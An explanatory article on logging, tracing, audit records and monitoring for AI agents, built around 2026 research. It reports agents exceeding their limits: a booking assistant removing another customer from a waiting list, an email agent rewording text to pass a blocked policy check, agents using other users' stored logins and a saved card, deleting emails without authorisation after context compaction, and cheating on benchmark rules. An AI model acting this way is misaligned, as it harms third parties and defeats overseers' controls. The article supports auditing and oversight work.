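# Logging and Monitoring Standards for AI Agents

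## AI agents, their records and the people who read them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. The action may be a database query, an edit to a file, an email or a payment, so a mistake can change other people's systems. Logging an agent means keeping records of what it did. Monitoring it means measuring and watching it once it is in use. Standards for logging and monitoring specify what the records should contain and how far an outsider can rely on them.

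Many companies are adopting agents before they have worked out how to govern them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026), a review of 90 studies of agent records, cites a 2026 Deloitte report on this. In the report's survey, 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% reported having a mature model for governing them.

An agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces more text, which is the only way it can act. The harness is the program around the model. *Components of A Coding Agent*, a guide for programmers, describes it as the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. A tool call is a request in the model's output for the harness to run a function. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from first input to last action. The developer is the company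 that builds the model or the agent, and the operator is the company that deploys the agent.

### One pass through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the steps followed by Codex, the company's coding agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive at this call. The user's sentence is a small part of it. Codex also sends general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user's settings, and the name of the current folder.
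2. The harness sends the context to the model, which produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The output is either a final message or a tool call. Here it is a tool call, a shell command that displays the README, together with a summary of the model's reasoning.
3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness adds the tool call and its result to the context under a shared identifier and sends the longer text back to the model.

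The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message informing the user that it has added the diagram. Anthropic describes the same cycle for its coding agent, Claude Code. Many agents also write to a memory that outlasts the run. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps notes in text files and loads them into later contexts, so what happens in one run can change what the agent does days later.

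An agent's closing message is a poor guide to what happened. As Bolin points out, the main output of a coding agent is often the files it has changed. The operator also does not have the whole context. In Codex, OpenAI's server supplies the system message at the start of the prompt and decides the order of the first few items, and the operator receives the reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at one call, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the earlier items with a shorter list, part of which is also encrypted. Someone who saves only the last context of a long run therefore loses the text behind the early decisions.

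### Why an ordinary log holds too little

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of the events occurring within an organisation's systems and networks. It is usually a file of timestamped lines. In conventional software, a programmer wrote the path in advance, so a line that marks entry into a refund function, for example, points to a place in the source code, and anyone with the code and the input can work out most of the rest. But an agent's source code is the same short loop whether the run goes well or badly, and the branch it takes depends on text that the model produced during the run.

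An Australian case from August 2026, which GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) summarises, shows what goes missing. An AI assistant had the task of booking gym classes. It reserved classes further ahead than the booking rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not then undo. It had done what the user asked for, by steps the user had not explicitly approved. A web server that handled such requests would write lines like these (invented for illustration):

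```
18:02:11   DELETE  /classes/417/waitlist/88   204
18:02:14   POST    /classes/417/bookings      201
```

Both numbers at the end are success codes. No program crashed and no request failed, so a tool that searches the log for errors finds none. The lines also don't show that a model chose the deletion, what it had read beforehand, or what the user had asked for, all of which a reader needs to judge the episode.

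*AgentTrace* (2026), a paper that proposes its own logging framework, traces the problem to current security and auditing tools, which were designed on the assumption that the same input produces the same behaviour, that the procedure can be inspected, or that the set of possible actions is limited. Ordinary software can be unpredictable too. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, recommends more than plain logs because systems spread over many machines commonly have problems that nobody can reproduce on a developer's laptop. But in conventional software that unpredictability is usually a defect, whereas agents vary between runs even when they are working properly.

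### Where the variation comes from

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, ran into this while examining the traces that OpenClaw leaves on disk. They found that the same request for a reminder could lead to different actions. The agent might create a scheduled job, or it might instead edit HEARTBEAT.md, a text file of tasks that it goes through periodically. They distinguish three sources of such variation:

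- Sampling in the model. For each next token the model assigns probabilities to the candidates and the software draws one. A different draw early on can lead to another line of reasoning and another tool. (Output can vary even with the random draw switched off.)
- Differences in the assembled context. Memory files and working files change between runs, so the model may receive a slightly different text even though the user typed the same sentence.
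- Outside services that change. A search engine, a calendar or a booking site returns whatever is true at that moment, and the operator cannot ask for last week's answer again.

Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable under their control and still could not get OpenClaw to behave identically from run to run. Configuration files, stored credentials, directory layouts and the pattern in which files appeared stayed consistent, but reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it acts), the sequence of tool choices and the agent's memory entries varied. They attribute the consistent records to rule-based software and the variable ones to the model's planning. They studied one agent on one operating system and did not measure how much each source contributes, so which records stay consistent may differ somewhat in other products. However, most agents divide work between rule-based software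 and a model in this way, so I expect the broad pattern to apply to them too.

An investigator can therefore predict where to look but not what will be there. An empty schedule does not show that nobody asked for a reminder, since the agent may have written it elsewhere. The record also needs a separate entry for each source of variation. It has to include the model's original output, because a second query may return a different answer. It also has to include the context as the harness sent it, because the files behind it will have changed, and each tool's reply as it arrived.

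### Log, trace, audit record, observability, monitoring

People in the field often use these words loosely, and the differences matter more for agents than they did before. A log, as above, is a series of event records, and nothing in it need connect one line to the next. A trace supplies the connection. In OpenTelemetry's usage it follows a single request through all the services that handle it, and it consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, with a name, times, further details and a place beneath the operation that contains it. Applied to an agent, the run takes the place of the request, and every model call and tool call gets a span. The gym episode might look like this (again invented):

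```
run: book a place in Thursday's class
  model call 1
    tool call: read class page           class full, one person waiting
  model call 2
    tool call: delete waiting-list entry success
  model call 3
    tool call: create booking            success
```

The record now shows that the deletion came after the model had read that the class was full. Wang and colleagues note that such records are only partly structured. The tracing software sets the hierarchy and the labels, but the parts that explain a decision, such as the user's question and the model's messages, are free text.

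An audit record is "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events", according to one definition in NIST's *audit log* entry. Under NIST's *audit trail* entry, the records must also allow a reader to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around a security-relevant transaction, from its beginning to its result. A NIST security control, reproduced on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page, lists the usual minimum contents: what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the people or other entities involved.

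Older security usage did not distinguish between logs and audit records. MITRE's *Terminology*, from a project to standardise event records, treats "audit record" and "log entry" as synonyms. The distinction is useful for agents because developers write much of a harness's log for debugging and may change or delete it as they please, whereas an audit record needs enough fields and enough protection for someone outside the team to rely on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. The trace above, for example, does not record whether the user had permitted the agent to touch other customers' places.

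A system's observability is the extent to which people can answer questions about it from outside, including questions nobody foresaw, without knowing its inner workings. OpenTelemetry's practical test is whether developers can track down a new problem with the data they already collect. For an agent, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of harness design, this typically requires structured logs of every model call, tool call, memory access and decision branch; traces that link each action to its causes; and metrics, meaning totals and rates such as step counts, error rates and token use. The review adds that these records can also affect the agent's next run, which is rare in ordinary software, because the harness can feed them back to the agent, for instance by storing a failed tool call in memory.

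In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring broadly as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, of a system that is at least partly in operation. Part of their case for monitoring is that the same input can lead to different behaviour, as described above, so tests before release cannot cover everything a system may do. An operator can monitor a system that has little observability, for example by counting its errors, but the gym assistant would have passed that check.

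### Three readers

Rao and colleagues sorted the material from three workshops and 87 papers into six kinds of monitoring, each with its question. Three of these correspond to people who open an agent's records with different purposes. (The other three concern the infrastructure, the system's quality and transparency for the humans who use it, and its large-scale effects.)

The operator wants to know whether the agent is working and, when it fails, why. Its engineers need the full contexts and tool results, because a misleading search result at step 6 may cause a bad action at step 40. The tools on the market serve these engineers better than they serve other readers of the records. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, found that most observability tools for agents collect the usual metrics, logs and traces and add functions such as experiment tracking, evaluation and prompt optimisation,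 all of which help improve the product.

The analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to alerts, has less time and needs to decide only whether an event is an incident and what to stop. In the gym's systems, the waiting-list deletion might look like valid requests from a legitimate customer. The analyst has to find out whether an agent is behind the account and whether someone has hijacked it, then choose between ending one run, withdrawing the agent's credentials and shutting down every copy. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, addressed these needs in July, shortly before the case became public. It advised organisations to make agents' activities visible throughout a task, which may include live monitoring, alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour,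 logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to interrupt or halt the agent (ASD, 2026).

A regulator usually comes in later and asks whether the operator followed the rules and who is responsible for the result. With the gym booking, that could be the user who gave the instruction, the operator that set the permissions or the developer whose model took the shortcut, depending on what led to the deletion. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Five Eyes group of allied countries, treats accountability as a separate risk, alongside privilege, design, behaviour and structural risks. The concern, according to a summary of the guidance by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, is that agentic systems can obscure what caused a particular action.

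One set of records rarely suits compliance, threat detection and debugging. According to TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for heads of security, compliance requires records that can be added to but not altered, while threat detection requires records that are complete and searchable. Engineers who debug an agent also need complete records, but they can usually do without the protection against changes and often need the records only briefly. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, which may be long enough for a developer investigating a fault from the day before, but is too short for a regulator who asks for the logs a month later.

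## What a record must let an auditor decide

An auditor who opens an agent's record after a complaint has to reach a finding that the operator may dispute. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work backwards from that finding to what the record must contain. They write an audit verdict as five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding (comply or violate, under a stated policy), r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the guarantee protecting the record against alteration. On this account, a record is sufficient if an auditor can fill in all five items from it. The paper calls a system that produces such records auditable. Auditing means reconstructing and judging a run, and accountability is the ability to decide whether the system complied and who was responsible if it didn't.

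### One email, field by field

The paper's running example is a company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. The paper then adds a complication. A policy check had blocked an earlier email, the agent had changed the text and tried again, and a human had approved the second attempt. A sufficient record of the run might look like this (details invented for illustration):

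```
1  delegation      from: Dana (support)    to: email agent
                   task: answer customer 4471 about a late refund
2  database query  arguments: customer 4471, all fields
                   result: name, address, account number, refunds
3  API call        arguments: refund 9920
                   result: paid on 3 May
4  send email      arguments: recipient, text A
                   policy decision: block (account number found)
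                   result: not sent
5  send email      arguments: recipient, text B      retry of: 4
                   policy decision: no account number found;
                   hold for human approval
6  approval        by: Omar (team lead)     covers: step 5, text B
7  send email      continues: 5
                   result: accepted by mail server
```

Every entry would also carry a time and the identity of the component that acted. Removing fields one at a time shows why each is needed. Without the arguments in step 2, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent looked up the right customer. Without step 4, the email appears to have passed the check on the first attempt. With step 4 but no retry link, the auditor sees one blocked email and one sent email and has to guess whether the agent reworked the first to get it past the check. If the approval does not refer to text B, Omar may have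 approved some other version. Without step 1, the auditor cannot trace the email back past the email agent.

### Five conditions and how to measure them

Each item of the verdict depends on a different condition, and Nian and colleagues give each condition two measures.

| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate, record fidelity |
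| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage, gap burden |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether it complied? | Structural policy decidability rate, audit detection latency |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness, attribution chain depth |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Integrity strength, verification cost |

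Action recoverability concerns the policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. The action coverage rate is the share of these that left any trace in the record. If a run contained ten relevant actions and the record holds nine, coverage is 9/10 = 0.9. Record fidelity measures how much of each recorded action survives. For every recorded action, the auditor takes the fields needed to reconstruct its effect, works out what share of them the record contains, and averages the shares. Suppose each action needs five fields, six of the nine records are complete and the other three have three fields each:

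(6 × 5/5 + 3 × 3/5) / 9 = 7.8 / 9 ≈ 0.87

Since every action here needs the same number of fields, this equals 39 fields out of 45. The missing tenth action does not lower the score because the average covers only recorded actions. An operator could even raise fidelity to 1.0 by deleting the three poor records, but this would lower coverage to 0.6, so neither figure means much without the other.

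To measure lifecycle coverage, the paper divides a run into segments, each a stretch of consecutive steps in the same phase. The email run has six segments: delegation, lookup (steps 2 and 3), first attempt, retry, approval and delivery. A log that leaves out steps 4 to 6 covers three of the six, so its phase coverage is 0.5. Its gap burden, the number of missing steps, is three. The paper includes gap burden because a log with a phase coverage of 0.9 could be missing one step or a thousand.

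For policy checkability, the paper considers only structural policies, meaning rules that a machine can check against recorded fields. A check has three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or undecidable from this record. The decidability rate is the share of policies that do not come out undecidable. The company in the example might have four:

- The agent may query only the customer named in its task.
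- An email may go out only if the scan found no account number in it.
- A human must approve every email that follows a query of customer records.
- The approver must be someone other than the person who set the task.

If the log records that an approval took place but not who gave it, an auditor can settle the first three but not the fourth, so the rate is 3/4 = 0.75. Audit detection latency is the time between a violation and when someone could first establish it from the record.

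Responsibility attribution traces an action from the component that carried it out back to the person or service that started it. Suppose the mail tool acted for a writing agent, which acted for a coordinating agent, which acted for Dana. A log that names only the tool and the writing agent recovers two of the four links. Attribution completeness counts only actions whose whole chain is recovered, so this email counts as a failure. Chain depth is the average number of links recovered, so the email adds two to the total being averaged. Integrity strength ranks the record's protection on a scale from none to digital signatures, and verification cost is the time needed to check that protection.

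A run counts as auditable if seven of the measures meet thresholds chosen for the deployment, but the paper gives no guidance on how to set them. Detection latency, chain depth and verification cost have no threshold because they describe how burdensome the audit is. The paper's conventions for empty cases also need care, since an operator with no written policies gets a decidability rate of 1 because no policy is left undecided.

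A more basic problem with these numbers is that their denominators depend on what actually happened, and nobody can count an action from a log that omits it. An operator can measure coverage in a test where it knows every step, or compare the log with an independent source such as the mail server's records. In a live dispute, the coverage figure will often be an estimate.

### One missing field

Logging more events may not help, because a structural policy is undecidable if the same required field is missing from the record of every step that could supply evidence for it. This is the paper's Proposition 1, which assumes that at least one such step exists.

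An auditor can decide the policy only if the fields recovered from all the steps in S together include every field in F. Since f is missing from every step, it is also missing from the combined fields, so the auditor cannot decide the policy.

In the email example, if the log format has no field for the approver's identity, the fourth rule is undecidable for every email the agent sends, as is any other rule that depends on who approved what. Adding more entries in the same format doesn't help, and later analysis can't recover information that left no trace. Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep, and it does follow almost directly from the definition of "decidable". It is still useful before deployment, because an operator can compare its rules with its log format and find the ones that no record in that format could decide.

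A record may contain every required field and still not let an auditor decide whether the agent followed a policy, for example because it names the approver of a different email. The required fields can also depend on the case. Under a rule that a team lead must approve each email before it is sent, the auditor needs the approver's role only if the approval came before the email was sent, because a late approval breaks the rule whatever the approver's role was.

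Incomplete logs were a problem for policy checking long before language models. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) presents a way to check records against privacy laws such as HIPAA, the US law on health data, and identifies incomplete logs as one of the main obstacles to automatic enforcement.

### Where the framework is weakest

The paper argues that each of the five conditions can fail while the other four appear to hold, and that candidates for a sixth either reduce to one of the five (timeliness is detection latency) or limit how an operator may collect evidence, as privacy does. It offers no formal proof that the list is complete. The first two conditions also overlap, because the paper treats approvals and delegations both as relevant actions and as phases, so one lost approval lowers two scores. The retry link is still a reason to keep them apart,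 because a log can hold both attempts at the email in full without showing that one was a reworking of the other.

An auditor can apply the four rules above without knowing the agent's reasons, since Omar either approved text B or did not. But an engineer who wants to stop the agent from putting account numbers in emails probably does need to know them. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes an audit trail for agents that would record the reasoning behind each action as well as the request that triggered it.

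A harder problem is telling "did not happen" from "was not recorded". If the log shows no approval, the agent may have skipped it, or the approval system may have failed to write its entry. Phase coverage counts only phases that occurred, so it cannot separate the two. Nian and colleagues leave the matter open but suggest explicit markers for entering and leaving a phase. Yu's design comes close to this. Code wrapped around each function writes one entry before the function runs, another after it returns and a different one if it fails. An auditor who finds a "before" entry with nothing after it knows that something started but not how it ended. If neither entry exists, the function may not have run, or a programmer may have forgotten to wrap it. An auditor can treat a missing approval as a violation only with separate grounds for thinking that the system would have recorded one.

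The framework does not cover policies that call for judgement. The paper's example is a rule that the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer, which is uncomfortably close to the complaint that opens the paper. From a perfect record, a machine could establish that the scan ran and that Omar approved the text, but not whether the email disclosed something it should not have. The 2011 work on privacy laws had the same problem with legal clauses that depend on somebody's beliefs, and it left those parts to human input. For such rules, the record has to keep the material a person would need to judge, which here means the full text of the email and the customer data the agent had read.

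### Evidence from public projects

To show that current systems fall short, Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them (44%) critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tool functions that accept the model's input without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that auditability depends on security, because a tool with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, and actions cannot be attributed to agents that do not authenticate each other.

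That makes the scan indirect evidence at best. A tool's security does not determine how much it logs. For example, a tool that runs any command the model gives it can still log every command in full. The scan did not count missing fields, unrecorded retries or broken chains, so we cannot use it to calculate any of the measures above.

The count is also uncertain. The scanner reads code without running it, and only 134 of the 617 findings fell in its highest confidence tier. In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), who built the scanner and also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, tested it on 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, a precision of 87%. It appears to do much worse on large projects. A later version produced 680 raw findings on OpenClaw, the personal assistant, and its own automatic triage set aside 615 (90.4%) as probably false, mostly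 because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the scanner with their own rival tool and checked its output by hand. They confirmed none of its findings in one agent application and three in another, with many false positives.

Nian and colleagues checked eleven earlier works on evaluating, monitoring and auditing AI systems against their own five conditions. None met all five, and lifecycle coverage and integrity were most often missing. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, open-source tools are most mature at capturing agents' logs, while fewer are built mainly to structure those logs for analysis. Neither work reports a complete audit of a deployed agent against all five conditions, so it is unknown how far a typical commercial system falls short.

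### Who asked for it

The responsible party is often the hardest item to fill in. Even Aegis, the same research group's filter that checks and signs a record of every tool call, captures the immediate executor and only part of the chain above it. Each component in a chain may have a valid identity and log its step correctly, yet the log may not connect the last action to a person. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), this happens because agents in the middle discard or summarise the original task and its limits. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

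Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that it is impossible in general to work out the chain afterwards from an ordinary trace. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a user to an agent. A trace records which event caused which. Suppose one agent works under two delegations at once and uses a file store (Drive), a chat service (Slack) and a wiki (Confluence). The first two columns below show the log, and the other two are both consistent with it.

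| Event | Trace | Delegation, if it follows the trace | Delegation, if it follows the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive: read | A | 1 | 1 |
| Slack: read | B | 2 | 2 |
| Drive: read | A | 1 | 1 |
| Confluence: read | B | 2 | 2 |
| Slack: post | B | 2 | 2 |
| Drive: write | B | 2 | 1 |

(In the paper's printed version, the last event belongs to trace A, which makes the two assignments identical. The table moves it to trace B so that they differ.) The general proof does not depend on the example. If no field in the log records which delegation an event belonged to, an analyst can reassign events between delegations without changing any entry, so the true assignment cannot be determined from the entries. If the final write turned out to have exposed confidential data, an auditor could not tell from the log which user's authority the agent was using.

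The system therefore has to record the delegation when the action takes place. Mishra and Sharad explain that a session number is not enough, because sub-agents open their own sessions, retries may open more, and a flat number cannot show that one delegation grew out of another. They propose a gateway between agents and tools that attaches a delegation identifier to every call and keeps a separate graph of which delegation led to which. The format also has to mark where telemetry is missing, so that an auditor can distinguish those gaps from actions that were not delegated. The scheme does not establish intent. If hidden instructions in a document hijack the agent, its actions still count under the delegation of the user who started it.

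Proposed record formats differ in how much of the chain each entry includes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample entry for a call between two agents, with the caller, the agent called, the parent step, the permissions used and the outcome. It has no field for the human who started the chain, so an auditor has to trace the parent steps back to that person, and can't if any agent along the way failed to log. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework, includes the entire chain in every entry, starting with the original principal. It also separates the agent that chose the action from the one that carried it out, and lists the rules checked and their results. Each entry includes the authority in force at that moment, which covers only the actions that everyone in the chain is allowed to take. If Dana may read refunds but not issue them, no agent acting for her can issue one,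 whatever its own permissions. These entries are longer, but an auditor can still use each one when others are missing.

Both approaches get harder when the chain crosses company boundaries. OAuth is the common standard by which a user grants an application limited access. According to *AI Identity* (2026), it handles a single step of delegation well, but the chain is no longer tied to the original user once agents delegate to further agents. If agents at three companies take part, no standard ensures that the three logs refer to one another or even have compatible formats.

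A complete chain also doesn't settle who should answer for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) doubts that a user can reasonably be expected to check agents many steps away. It suggests "liability firebreaks", agreed points in the chain where an agent would either assume full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. An auditor would then need the record to show which of the two happened. When several agents shape an outcome together, there is no single chain, so *Auditable Agents* uses a graph of who influenced whom instead.

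### Authorship when the logs are gone

Sometimes the log never reaches the auditor, for example because an employee copied an agent's output into a report or because several companies each hold a fragment of the log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermarking method, implicit execution tracing, for recovering at least which agent wrote which part of the text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities from which the model draws its next token. An auditor who holds a registry of the keys slides a window along the finished text, scores how well each agent's key fits, and looks for the points where the best-fitting key changes.

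The team tested this on conversations among four to six agents arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, all running a small Llama model. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models asked to guess the speakers from the text alone scored below 33%. Two existing watermarks, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached about 74% to 84%, so most of the gain over guessing comes from giving each agent a keyed watermark.

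Finding the agent at fault is harder than finding the author of a passage. The researchers removed all agent names from a benchmark's transcripts of failed multi-agent runs and asked a model which agent had caused each failure. With the recovered identities, the model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on how it searched the transcript, compared with at most 4.2% without them. The ordinary procedure, with the names intact, was right in 35% to 54% of cases. A method that is wrong more than three-quarters of the time may give an investigator a lead, but it could not support a finding of responsibility.

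The method also has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Every agent must apply its key as it writes, and an operator that rents a closed model would depend on the provider to build this in. Rewriting the text weakens the signal. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the marks. The watermark also covers only what agents write. In the email case, it might identify which agent wrote the sentence that identified the customer, but Omar's approval, the blocked first attempt and the database query would leave no mark in the text.

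## Recording an agent's memory and other state

A complete log of an agent's actions may still not explain them, because the cause may lie outside the run. Agents keep notes, follow standing instructions and use permissions granted weeks earlier. These are part of the agent's state, which is everything that persists between steps or runs and can change what the agent does later. An auditor needs the state as it was when the agent acted, because the agent or its users have often changed it by the time someone complains.

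### A note that moves the wrong flight

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, describe an assistant that serves several people from one shared memory. While working for Alice, it saves her airline login. Later Bob asks it to change his flight, and it retrieves Alice's login and may change her flight instead. Nobody has attacked the system, and the password is genuine. The records might look like this (details invented for illustration):

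```
3 March    session 12, user: Alice
   memory write   note 31, version 1
                  text: "Airline login: user 5550142, password [masked]"
                  owner: Alice       source: session 12, step 8

24 March   session 57, user: Bob
1  user message   "Move my flight to Friday"
2  memory read    query: airline login     returned: note 31, version 1
3  model call     context includes: "Your airline login: user 5550142 ..."
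4  tool call      log in          account: Alice     result: success
5  tool call      move booking    account: Alice     result: success
```

A list of actions would contain only steps 4 and 5. From those, an auditor could suspect a stolen password, a hijacked agent or a deliberate request from Bob. With the note's number from step 2, the auditor can find the write record of 3 March, which gives the owner and the session the note came from. Step 3 shows that the harness presented the login as Bob's own and left out Alice's name. The version number matters because, if someone had since added "belongs to Alice" to note 31, an auditor who opened it in April might conclude that the agent had ignored a clear label.

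So and colleagues divide the harm into three events: another user's login enters the agent's context (exposure), the agent uses that login (misuse), and the other user's account changes.

Pr(change) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(misuse | exposure) × Pr(change | misuse)

This holds exactly if the agent can get the login only from its context and can change the account only by logging in. Each factor needs a different record: the context, the identity used for each tool call, and the account's state before and after the run.

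They tested this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. When all the users' past logins sat in one store, retrieval returned somebody else's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. The agents rarely used them. DeepSeek's model did so in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in three of 60 with another. So and colleagues then built a stress test in which the memory lacked the user's own login for one app and offered a single foreign one, worded as the user's record. All seven models acted in the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. DeepSeek's did so in 31, and the other user's account changed in 10 of those, so the formula gives

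1 × 31/35 × 10/31 = 10/35 ≈ 0.29

The test shows what can go wrong under bad conditions but does not estimate how often it happens in use. Adding the owner's name to each note, with nothing else changed, lowered misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Adding a wrong name brought much of the misuse back, so the harness should take the owner's name from the authenticated session. Checks on task success missed many of these errors. In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official test while using another user's access. In one of them, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card.

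Labels help less with preferences than they did with logins. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) reports agents applying other users' preferences, such as a taste for business-class flights, even though the harness had labelled each preference with its owner and given priority to those of the current user. An operator can avoid most of this by giving each user a separate store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments with synthetic users in which separate stores blocked the leak, and so did ownership checks on retrieved entries. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a corrupt entry in a memory that agents share can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because every agent trusts the store.

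Runs can also share state that nobody set up as memory. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined test environments that were supposed to keep runs apart. In one environment, separate browser sessions used the same application accounts. In a second, one attempt could overwrite the result files of a different attempt. The record should therefore list the accounts, databases and folders that each run could reach.

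### What to capture

| State | What to record | What an action list leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The exact text and data sent at each model call | What the model had in front of it |
| Memory | Each write, with author, source, owner and version; each read, with the query and the notes returned | Whether an old note influenced the action |
| Summaries | The summary, the text it replaced and the model that wrote it | Whether an instruction had dropped out |
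| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and parameters as sent to the model | Which other tools the agent could have chosen |
| Permissions | What the agent could do, who allowed it and every change | Whether the action was permitted that day |
| Scheduled jobs | The creator, instructions and timing of each job, and a log of its runs | Why the agent acted when no user had written to it |
| Sub-agents | The parent run, the task handed down and the result | Whether an instruction came from a person or another agent |
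| Model | The name requested, the name the provider reports, and the settings | Whether two runs used the same model |

Tool definitions are worth recording, even though they look like documentation, because a longer or more favourable description can make an agent choose a tool more often, according to research that Hagar (2026) reviews in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. The record includes both the model name the operator requested and the one the provider reported because a provider can change the model behind a name. If the operator requests a general name and the provider reports a dated version, the reported name is more useful, though its accuracy depends on the provider's honesty and care.

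A memory also needs a link to its source because it is usually an interpretation. Suppose a user asks for an aisle seat on one flight and the agent saves "prefers aisle seats". Even an exact record of that note wouldn't show that the agent had generalized from a single request. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) therefore focuses mainly on whether the history justified a memory when it was written, rather than whether the agent can recall it later. *Eywa* (2026) describes a memory system built around this problem. It first stores the user's messages in an unalterable form, then derives memories from them and checks each against its source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that keeping this history conflicts with the purpose of a memory, since agents benefit from compact notes that change, while accountability requires the notes' origins and earlier versions.

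### Context compaction

Agents such as Codex replace the older part of a long conversation with something shorter, which is called context compaction. Harnesses usually do this when the context reaches 90–95% of the model's limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that most popular agents ask a model to write a summary, and that Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. An action log doesn't show whether compaction has removed an instruction.

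Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until they told it to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and the agent received a scripted message to carry on, which didn't authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and 28 of those (37%) ended in a deletion, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction explains many of the deletions but not all of them.

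That experiment used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Across models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first summary and 1.93 by the tenth. The number rises because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a lost rule.

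They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries lost 6.2% of feature requests but about 36% of the instructions on how to work or what not to touch. An agent can often recover a feature request by rereading its own files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payments folder" may exist only in the conversation. Auditors need such instructions to judge whether an action was a violation.

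A rule missing from a summary does not prove that compaction caused the violation. In the ProgramBench runs, cheating began before the first compaction, and Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it. To establish whether the violation came before the summary, an auditor needs the time of each summary and the context it replaced. Searching for the original words may not be enough, since summaries reword what they keep. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for stored content that an agent reuses after a summary has transformed it.

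One method that Salle and colleagues tried saves the full history to a file before each compaction, which incidentally produces the right evidence, and tells the agent where to find the file. The method did not raise scores on any benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for replicating research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An operator that wants the file only as evidence can save it where the agent has no access, which should avoid that drop.

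### Snapshots and event sourcing

An operator can preserve changing state by saving full copies (snapshots) or by recording each change and rebuilding the state when someone needs it. The second method is event sourcing. If S₀ is the starting state and eₙ the nth recorded change, then

Sₙ = apply(eₙ, Sₙ₋₁)

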